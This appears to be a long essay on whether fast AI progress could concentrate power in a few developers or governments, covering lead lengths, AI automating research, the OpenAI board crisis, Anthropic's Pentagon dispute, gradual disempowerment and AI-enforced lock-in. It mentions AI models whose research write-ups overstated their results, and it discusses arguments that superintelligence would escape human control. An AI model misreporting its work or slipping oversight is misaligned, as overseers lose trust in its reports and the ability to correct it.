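Training a strong model may also require less computing power than people thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train and scored 147 on the Capabilities Index. Kimi K2 Thinking,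 which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later, scored 145 with less than a hundredth of the computing power. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but the difference in computing power would still be big even if the estimate were far off.

The savings may come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 are about equally good at predicting text, which the first and usually largest stage of training teaches, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index and GPT-4o scored 127. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

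This helps followers only if they know the methods. Rivals with enough money and chips can match a giant training run, but they have to discover, copy or steal a clever technique, so secrecy becomes more valuable when capability depends on techniques. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's report before publication, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

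### What happened when developers restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. The company instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. For a time, a private company chose who could use what may have been the world's best hacking tool.

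Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. The advantage did not last long. By October, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, around the time of the Mythos release. That does not make it as good as Mythos, but it was still dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used it to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

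The US government then restricted access too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on 9 June, but a US export-control directive had taken it off the market by 26 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that day, at first only to "trusted partners", as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

These episodes are evidence both for and against the first premise. Access to the strongest systems narrowed for a while as they became more capable, which is one of the mechanisms that worry people. But Anthropic withdrew its product when the government told it to, so the company was still subject to state control. The executive branch, which could decide what a company sold and to whom, gained power instead. Control over AI companies may turn out to be a more important form of concentration than the companies' own lead.

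### Whether AI can do AI research yet

The argument that leads will widen by themselves depends on AI that can replace human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a direct test of this by Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave the same research problem to AI models that had never seen the paper and asked them to invent a method that worked as well.

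OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both failed, achieving 15% and 2% of the human method's improvement respectively, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, and they already knew about the method, so they weren't inventing it.

This test was hard because the models had to match a human success that was good enough to publish, and most human researchers who try to improve a training method don't manage that either. It also covered only one method. But other tests have had similar outcomes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected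 both results.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others. The agents differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. If models vary that much as researchers, having the best one in-house is a real advantage, even before any model can work alone.

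AI already speeds up research that humans direct. Anthropic estimates that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and contributed in some way to more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

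These numbers can be reconciled with Epoch AI's test. Much of AI research consists of writing code, launching experiments and watching them run, and a company can go faster by automating these jobs while people still supply the ideas. METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In Chan and colleagues' model, an intelligence explosion begins when AI does all of the research, which has not happened. A weaker version of the feedback has apparently started at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be why neither has pulled away from the other.

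### Whether slow diffusion keeps power spread out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal technology", one that will transform society, but only at the pace of earlier general purpose technologies such as electricity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that a new AI ability takes time to affect the economy because companies have to build products around it, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. They think rivals catch up in the meantime, with hostile states able to match frontier abilities within months and the public at most a few months behind.

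If this is right, a company will lose its technical lead before it can turn it into much power. A company that is six months ahead gains little if its customers take five years to reorganise, because by then they can choose among several suppliers. The lags in the table support the claim that rivals soon catch up, and the adoption figures are at least consistent with the claim that customers adopt slowly.

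In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan update the position. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Gaining power over a country looks like an open-ended task, so if the chasm persists, it would limit what the leader in AI could do with its systems.

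One reply is that a developer may gain power before its technology spreads, because it can use the technology itself. A company that automates its own research does not have to wait for hospitals or car makers to adopt AI. Leading developers already use AI far more than other organizations do. Claude contributes to more than 90% of Anthropic's research, while only about a quarter of American businesses use AI at all. Slow diffusion could even make power more concentrated by leaving courts, regulators and armies without the tools to notice what a developer is doing or to resist it.

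Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so they rely on better defences rather than slow diffusion to cope with misuse. The same reasoning applies to a developer willing to seek power by hacking. But ruling requires people to obey. Someone who breaks into a ministry's computers can steal secrets or shut down services, but that does not make its officials obey.

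So slow diffusion protects better against some routes to power than others. It delays a coup by robot soldiers or a company's attempt to dominate the economy by selling AI, but it does little to stop a developer from secretly widening its technical lead. The remaining disagreement is about whether a large enough technical lead, bigger than any yet seen in AI, would let its owner do without everyone else's cooperation.

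Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restricting AI could concentrate power in government. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, they argue, a government would have to control open-weight models and decide which systems companies may release, and this could become a permanent expansion of its power as new technologies arrived. They propose making society more resilient instead, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their own software. They admit that this requires many agencies to act competently and that the US government has not been good at it.

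### Two earlier technological leads

British industrialisation, the usual example of a technology that made one country dominant, gave Britain the largest share of world manufacturing for 40 years at most. By the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, Britain's share rose from about 2% in 1750 to about 23% in 1880, but it didn't pass China's until around 1860, and the United States had overtaken Britain by 1900. Industrial wealth helped Britain build a navy and an empire that at its peak ruled roughly a quarter of the world's people, but Britain never had anything like control over the other great powers.

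Ding argues that Britain's lead came more from using inventions widely than from making them first. In the late 1700s, British ironmakers adopted a process that made wrought iron cheap. Iron brought Britain no large monopoly profits, and its main effect on growth began only around 1815, after iron machinery had spread. He told ChinaTalk, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that the gradual spread of mechanisation mattered more than the famous boom in cotton textiles.

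The United States overtook Britain in a similar way. Britain, France and Germany were ahead in science in the late nineteenth century and made very sophisticated machine tools, but American factories used such tools across more industries. Ding credits this partly to training. Within a few decades of the act that created land-grant universities, the number of American universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred, and many taught engineering.

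Britain tried to protect its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but people evaded both rules. Samuel Slater, who had learned as an apprentice how English cotton-spinning machines worked, left for America in 1789 and helped build similar ones in Rhode Island.

Ding inferred from this history that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity. His sample is small, only the three industrial revolutions, and in each of them people had to learn to use the machines. AI that could reorganise a factory by itself might spread much faster. That would weaken the argument from slow diffusion, but not necessarily the argument that wide use matters more than invention.

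The American nuclear monopoly was shorter but, in one respect, far more complete, because no other country could respond in kind to a nuclear attack. It lasted about four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped end it early, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. American intelligence badly overestimated its country's lead, and in July 1949 still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

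The nuclear monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little leverage. The bomb may have hastened Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much, and it may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe. But it did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or Stalin from blockading West Berlin a few months later, and it did not get the Soviet Union to accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy. American leverage was limited partly because the country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and partly because its leaders were unwilling to start a war to keep their monopoly, although a few prominent people urged them to threaten one.

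Neither lead gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate everyone else. Britain's lead lasted a long time but was only partial. The American monopoly was complete, but it covered only nuclear weapons and lasted four years. A lead in AI could differ from both, because AI might eventually be able to govern and to design better AI, while a bomb cannot govern a city or design a better bomb. If so, even a one-year monopoly on AI could matter more than America's four years. Still, the nuclear case is a reason not to assume that whoever has a superior technology will be able, or willing, to use it to rule.

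### An unfinished transition

Most of the data on how far leading developers are ahead of their rivals come from released models. If a developer had an internal system a year ahead of its rivals, the public indexes would miss it until the developer released it or let an outside evaluator such as METR inspect it. METR looked at one company, and readers of its report cannot see some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

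The effect of speed is also hard to isolate, because there is no slower transition to compare with this one. Isolating it would require knowing how many developers would be competing now if progress had continued at its earlier rate. Progress sped up between 2024 and 2026 while the same three developers stayed in the lead, but training costs, export controls and the shortage of computing power could have kept others out even if it hadn't.

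The most worrying mechanisms would begin only once AI could do nearly all research or replace most soldiers and officials. Until then, a world heading toward extreme concentration could look much like one in which power stays dispersed. Both could have three close competitors, short lags between them, and companies that obey the law. The most informative evidence in the next few years would be whether companies' leads over their competitors, measured in months and including unreleased models, stay the same or shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

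## Whether the few who hold power could be influenced for the better

If a few people end up deciding how the transition goes, anyone who wants to improve the future has to reach them and know what to ask for. The usual reason for optimism is that a transition shaped by many people looks even harder to influence. Garfinkel asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well, in a way that would foreseeably improve the world today, and not much comes to mind. Thousands of manufacturers, engineers and investors each made small decisions, and a mill owner who refused to install spinning machines would mostly have lost customers to one who did. Even the aristocracy, which owned much of the land and dominated Parliament, missed out on a lot of the new wealth.

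Tobias Baumann applies the comparison to AI in his post on AI scenarios for the Center on Long-Term Risk. If advanced AI resembles an economy, there is no single agent to control, and its technical development would be about as hard to influence as industrialisation was. Large companies and governments would also have time to spend far more on safety than altruists can, so an extra researcher would add little. A sudden takeoff would catch most people unprepared, which makes early work more valuable. Baumann thinks people can directly shape only the first kind of advanced AI, because that AI would drive whatever came after it, so he calls the first transition an "event horizon".

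This supports the argument less than it seems to, because Baumann was asking whether people should do technical research on controlling AI. He considered a gradual transition more likely, and thought that in that case policy work, or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers, might be more promising. Laws, or changes in what people think is right, can still influence a technology that is hard to steer technically.

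Some people alive in 1780 did change the world in a lasting and foreseeably good way. In 1787, twelve men in London formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The campaigners weren't trying to steer industrialisation, so their example doesn't quite answer Garfinkel's question. They needed both hundreds of thousands of people to sign petitions and a single Parliament that could decide for the whole empire, so their success isn't clear evidence that either dispersed or concentrated power is easier to influence for the better.

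### Competing for influence

Everyone, including people with bad or merely selfish aims, has reason to try to influence the powerful. A simple contest model shows how this competition limits any one person's influence. Suppose someone puts effort e into influencing a decision, and rivals who want something else put in R. The first person's share of the influence is e/(e + R). If, to use invented numbers, e is 1 and R is 99, the share is 1%.

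Now suppose that 500 equally important people make the decisions, and both sides divide their effort equally among them. Each decision-maker receives 1/500 of a unit of effort from the first side and 99/500 from the other, so the first side still supplies 1% of the effort. Concentrating the power of all 500 in one person therefore doesn't make the outcome easier to influence.

Concentration of power makes influence easier for someone with special access, such as a friend or trusted adviser of the one person who holds power. It also helps if influencing each decision-maker takes a fixed amount of effort, such as the time needed to get a meeting and learn what they care about. This effort is a greater burden for the smaller of the groups competing for influence.

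| Situation | Calculation | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 1/(1 + 99) | 1% |
| 500 decision-makers | (1/500)/(1/500 + 99/500) | 1% |
| One decision-maker, with access worth five times as much | 5/(5 + 99) | 4.8% |
| 500 decision-makers, with fixed costs that use up half of the smaller side's effort | 0.5/(0.5 + 99) | 0.5% |
| One decision-maker, with access worth five times as much and rivals who try five times as hard | 5/(5 + 495) | 1% |

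Fixed costs matter less if the smaller side chooses its targets. In the example with 500 decision-makers, it could focus on about 65 of them and put more effort into each. If the rivals kept dividing their effort equally, the smaller side's overall share would be about 0.9%, nearly as much as with a single decision-maker.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because rivals probably would try harder. In the simplest economic model of a contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Many evenly matched competitors together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth to them. A prize worth ten times as much therefore attracts about ten times the spending, which cuts a small outsider's chance of winning to about a tenth of what it was. The decision is ten times as important, but the outsider's leverage stays about the same.

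Leverage does rise if the outsider cares about something that the rivals don't. A company lobbying over next year's AI rules has little reason to pay for benefits in the next century. If concentration raises the long-term stakes by more than it raises the profits at stake, rivals won't increase their efforts enough to match. The best opportunities would then be decisions that matter enormously in the long run but don't interest anyone with money. Baumann makes a similar exception for safety questions that companies and governments would otherwise neglect.

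The model leaves out how groups decide. If 500 people vote by majority and the rivals are united, winning five votes achieves nothing, whereas a 1% chance of persuading a lone ruler is still worth having. If the rivals are divided, five votes might decide a close contest. The model also wrongly treats decision-makers as if they had no opinions of their own. But it is useful for knowing what to look for in real cases: whether well-meaning people have access that others lack, and whether others also seek influence once the stakes are high.

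### The OpenAI board

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had about as much formal influence over an AI company as anyone could. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave few details.

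Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. One of those employees was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

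The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive but couldn't enforce their choice. Success might not have helped either, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have gone on building the same technology inside an ordinary company. Still, the board hardly tried to win over the employees or the public, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better-prepared board could do.

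The employees won because OpenAI couldn't replace them. If AI had already been doing nearly all of the company's research, their threat to resign would have mattered much less. The board might then have won, or Altman might have been able to ignore the board if he had controlled the AI systems and the computers they ran on. Stead and Hobbs suggest something like the second possibility when they list boards and senior executives among the people company leaders have always relied on but could replace with loyal AI.

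### Anthropic and the Department of War

Some of OpenAI's early employees got access in another way, by leaving over disagreements with the company's direction and founding Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic became one of the few leading developers. By early 2026, it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and had been the first of these developers to deploy models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

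Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

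OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's model had initially been the only one available on those networks, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. The department had found replacements for it in about two months.

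This weakness comes from competition. If the government needs only one supplier out of eight, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.5 to the power of 8, or about 0.4%. If only one company could do the work, the chance would be 50%. In this respect, concentration would have given one company's good intentions more influence.

But a sole supplier would also be a more tempting target for coercion. Dwarkesh Patel, who signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that the dispute revealed how much leverage the government has. It approves the power stations that data centres need, enforces competition law, and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War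 law. With only three leading developers, the government has few companies to pressure, though Patel doesn't think a larger number would help much.

His reason is that surveillance doesn't need the best model. He estimates that having AI look at a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, and that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. He expects that by 2028 the government could run an open-weight model and ignore the developers' objections. If he's right, persuading every leading company to refuse would delay this use of AI by a year or two. The companies' choices matter more for abilities that only the strongest models have.

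The refusal may still have affected other developers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* listed three limits, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to other developers. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the contract might not prevent such uses. Even so, OpenAI found it worthwhile to claim limits like Anthropic's, which could make it easier for staff and journalists to hold the company to them.

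Anthropic's court cases have had mixed results, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had "manipulated" its product in the law's sense by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

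The majority's reasoning matters beyond this contract because training is the most direct way for a developer to give its systems limits that a customer can't easily remove. If those limits are a legal ground for excluding the developer, people who influence an AI company have less influence over the state. But the ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

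### Who turns up when the stakes are high

Outsiders also supported Anthropic in the Washington case. By 17 March, eight days after Anthropic filed its petition, they had submitted twelve supporting briefs, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a former CIA director joined them in October.

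Anthropic still lost that round, because two of the three judges read the statute differently. Contrary to the contest model, each side's share of the influence clearly wasn't proportional to its share of the effort. The government had fewer allies in court, but it benefited from the judges' reluctance to second-guess the military during a conflict, which the court had mentioned in April when it refused to suspend the designation. Some decision-makers lean so far one way from the start that a lot of extra effort changes little.

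In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favoured strict AI rules. Few charities that work on the long-term effects of AI could match that from their own budgets. Baumann expected a fast transition to be less crowded because it would take people by surprise. AI is already an issue in elections and courts, so a complete surprise looks unlikely, though the pace could still surprise people.

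### Laws and elections

Campaigners have also had some success with ordinary legislation, where hundreds of people share the decision. California's governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in September 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

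New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

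These laws are evidence that people can influence AI companies without knowing anyone who runs one. If a campaigner persuades one state legislature to pass a law, it binds every large developer that does business in the state, so influencing developers can take little initial effort even when power is dispersed. Other states can then copy the law.

The laws are also weak. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor had them cut to $1 million before she signed, an amount OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. None of the three laws stops a company from building or using a powerful system, and none addresses who controls it. Passing them is also slow. California took 15 months to get from a veto to a milder law in force, and a takeoff lasting a year would have ended by then.

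Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that AI didn't seem to decide many races, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It judged strong federal AI legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

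So more money didn't buy the industry more influence, at least in this election. A campaign that agrees with voters has an advantage that money doesn't provide. People concerned with the next thousand years may not have that advantage, because voters may care more about their electricity bills.

### Whether the powerful would still need to listen

Voters, employees and soldiers can all make demands because somebody needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends this point to whole governments and economies. It argues that they serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because they can't run without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of output for more than a century, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, accounts for about 70%.

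The paper's argument about states resembles the intelligence curse, in which governments stop serving citizens whose taxes they no longer need. In the milder version of this future, Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while AI systems draft the laws, advise politicians on which to pass, and explain existing law to them.

This suggests that people who hope to influence the powerful will have fewer opportunities as automation proceeds. OpenAI's employees could overrule its board in 2023, but their successors may not have that power. Forethought likewise expects influence over AI projects to fall with time. Automation could therefore leave power with fewer people just as they stop needing others' help.

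A ruler who doesn't need anyone's support may still listen to other people. People give to strangers and keep promises to the dying without expecting a reward, and someone with no rivals to fear might find it easier to be generous. But influence would then depend on personal access, and an outsider with a good argument but no bargaining power would be competing with relatives, courtiers and old friends. AI advisers might have the best access, and whoever trained them could affect a ruler's decisions every day. That gives well-meaning people a reason to work on how AI systems give advice, but it also gives people with worse motives a reason to try to control that advice.

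### Whether anybody would be steering

All of this assumes that the powerful can choose how to act, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. In their account, competition pushes companies and states to hand more decisions to AI, because those that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive, and eventually lose out to those that don't. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying, and without anyone planning it.

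The usual remedies may also just move the problem. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone, people will depend on the government for their income instead of on wages. The paper proposes tracking people's loss of influence, for instance by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

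Competitive pressure applies to three companies that are months apart, just as it does to the millions of people who take part in a gradual transition that nobody can steer. It therefore supports the argument for speed only if the leading company is far enough ahead to make a decision that slows it down without losing its lead. A fast takeoff with several close competitors could put a few people in charge without leaving any of them free to choose a different course.

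Some evidence suggests that competitors have more freedom than this. Anthropic told the court that its dispute with the government could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. It also kept Claude Mythos Preview off the public market, yet it shared the top of Epoch AI's index in October. It lost the military as a customer, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but nobody displaced it in the rest of the market. However, a few months is a short test, and a company growing that fast can more easily keep principles that a struggling one might drop.

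*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress came in bursts, institutions would have some time between them to notice what they had lost and take it back. Owners and politicians would presumably still be human for much of the process, and could reverse decisions whose results were obviously bad. But governments have known about climate change for decades and have still found it difficult to act against their short-term interests.

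Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, gives a more radical reason to doubt that anyone would be in charge. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would absorb power rather than give it to its makers. Meaningful control, as he defines it, requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He expects them to fail at all of this when the system is faster and cleverer than they are, and concludes that the first developer to build superintelligence would control it only briefly, if at all.

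His main illustration is a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the office. Her staff can't wait for her, so they find well-meaning ways to work around her until she decides very little. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who is helping to build such systems, finds this quite persuasive in *Import AI 435*.

The analogy shows well how somebody could lose control without any rebellion. But slow people do sometimes control fast organisations. Shareholders who meet only once a year can still replace the management, because the law backs them and the staff accept it. Aguirre replies that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast, and about things too complex, for humans to have meaningful control over it. The disagreement is therefore about whether a loyal AI could explain the important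 choices well enough for a person to make them, which nobody knows. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, whose properties people can prove mathematically, might in theory remain under control if developers built them very slowly and carefully.

If Aguirre is right, a few people may still make an important decision, but they would make it earlier, when choosing whether to build superintelligence and with what precautions. Influencing how they planned to use it afterwards would make no difference. His view might also make leaders easier to persuade, because an executive who wants power could choose to slow down out of self-interest once convinced that winning the race wouldn't bring power. In the *FLI Newsletter November 2025*, the Future of Life Institute, which employs Aguirre and campaigns against superintelligence, describes the belief that the winner would gain unprecedented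 power and wealth as a dangerous mistake.

### Knowing what to ask for

Access to a powerful person is only useful to someone who knows which decision would be better. Advice with a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm has only a tenth of the expected value of advice that is certain to do good. Concentrated power increases the effect of both good and bad advice.

Garfinkel is pessimistic about this kind of foresight. He can think of few decisions that shaped the world for centuries, and fewer whose effects people could have recognised in advance as good or bad. Even if someone could determine one feature of the future, they would struggle to guess whether it would still be desirable once everything around it had changed.

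AI regulation already illustrates the difficulty, because Anthropic and Patel both want to prevent the abuse of AI but would ask the same legislator for opposite things. Anthropic has argued for regulation, saying that safety measures are expensive and companies won't adopt them unless their competitors have to. Patel thinks such laws would give a would-be despot the powers he needed, because terms like "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could decide a model trained to refuse illegal orders was dangerously autonomous and ban it.

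Warnings can backfire too. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November 2026, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the Washington court not to rehear Anthropic's case, citing the company's own statements about the threat frontier models pose to the world. Anthropic presumably made those statements to encourage caution, but its opponents used them to argue for more government control over the company.

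One way to reduce the risk of pushing in the wrong direction is to look for policies that people with very different values would support. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to do this by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are. They argue, for instance, that people should care more about avoiding technological accidents, whether they now care a little or a lot, and they reach similar conclusions about preventing reckless races between developers and helping countries cooperate.

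Two groups could agree on which catastrophe a president should prevent and still give opposite advice on how to prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues mention that one way to prevent a catastrophic failure of cooperation might be to favour a path on which some actor gains a decisive strategic advantage and can use it to stabilise the world. People who worry about extreme concentration of power want to prevent any actor from gaining such an advantage.

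## Whether decisions made by a few would last

Good advice to a powerful person improves the long-term future only if the results outlast that person, and political decisions often don't last. Mary I restored Catholicism in England after taking the throne in 1553, and had Protestants burned at the stake. She died five years later, and her half-sister Elizabeth I restored Protestantism. Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime after twelve years and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia after less than four.

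William MacAskill cites these rulers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) as evidence that people in power tend to entrench themselves and suppress rival beliefs. They are also evidence of how entrenchment fails. In the past, rulers died, could not choose what their successors would want, and faced inventions, natural disasters, rebels and foreign enemies that upset their plans. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these causes of failure. He doesn't think past turmoil guarantees more of it, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

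MacAskill builds on *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can still change, but only within a narrower range. For influence, MacAskill also requires that the event predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. This condition is hard to meet. Immortality, for instance, would surely shape the future, but it isn't obvious whether it would make the future better.

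### How a decision could become permanent

In the 2022 paper, decisions last mainly because an AI keeps a fixed goal. In MacAskill's retelling, a government that nobody can challenge writes a constitution, trains an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AI command of the police and army. The government stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The systems that enforce the constitution day to day will learn and change, so the government occasionally reloads the original AI to check that they still have the same aims. This is like the US Supreme Court being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant in the Constitution.

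Copying is a strong protection against errors. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. A more likely problem is that no developer can yet reliably give an AI the intended goal in the first place, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal would preserve the mistake just as accurately.

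A single country could set up such a constitution for itself, so this mechanism doesn't require a world government. The constitution could last for as long as the country stayed independent.

Rulers could also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that halted ageing would have a similar but less extreme effect. It would also give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, since they would live to enjoy it.

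Rulers might also keep their supporters. Most of the beings that a future society creates will probably be AI systems, and somebody will choose their preferences. A dictator could create a population that sincerely admired him and would never rebel, so he would not need to spy on it. Designed preferences could also stop a society's values from changing even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, people might unintentionally end that progress by giving their descendants and their AI systems the conventional views of the day. People might even edit their own minds, for example to make their faith unshakeable, and their neighbours might expect them to.

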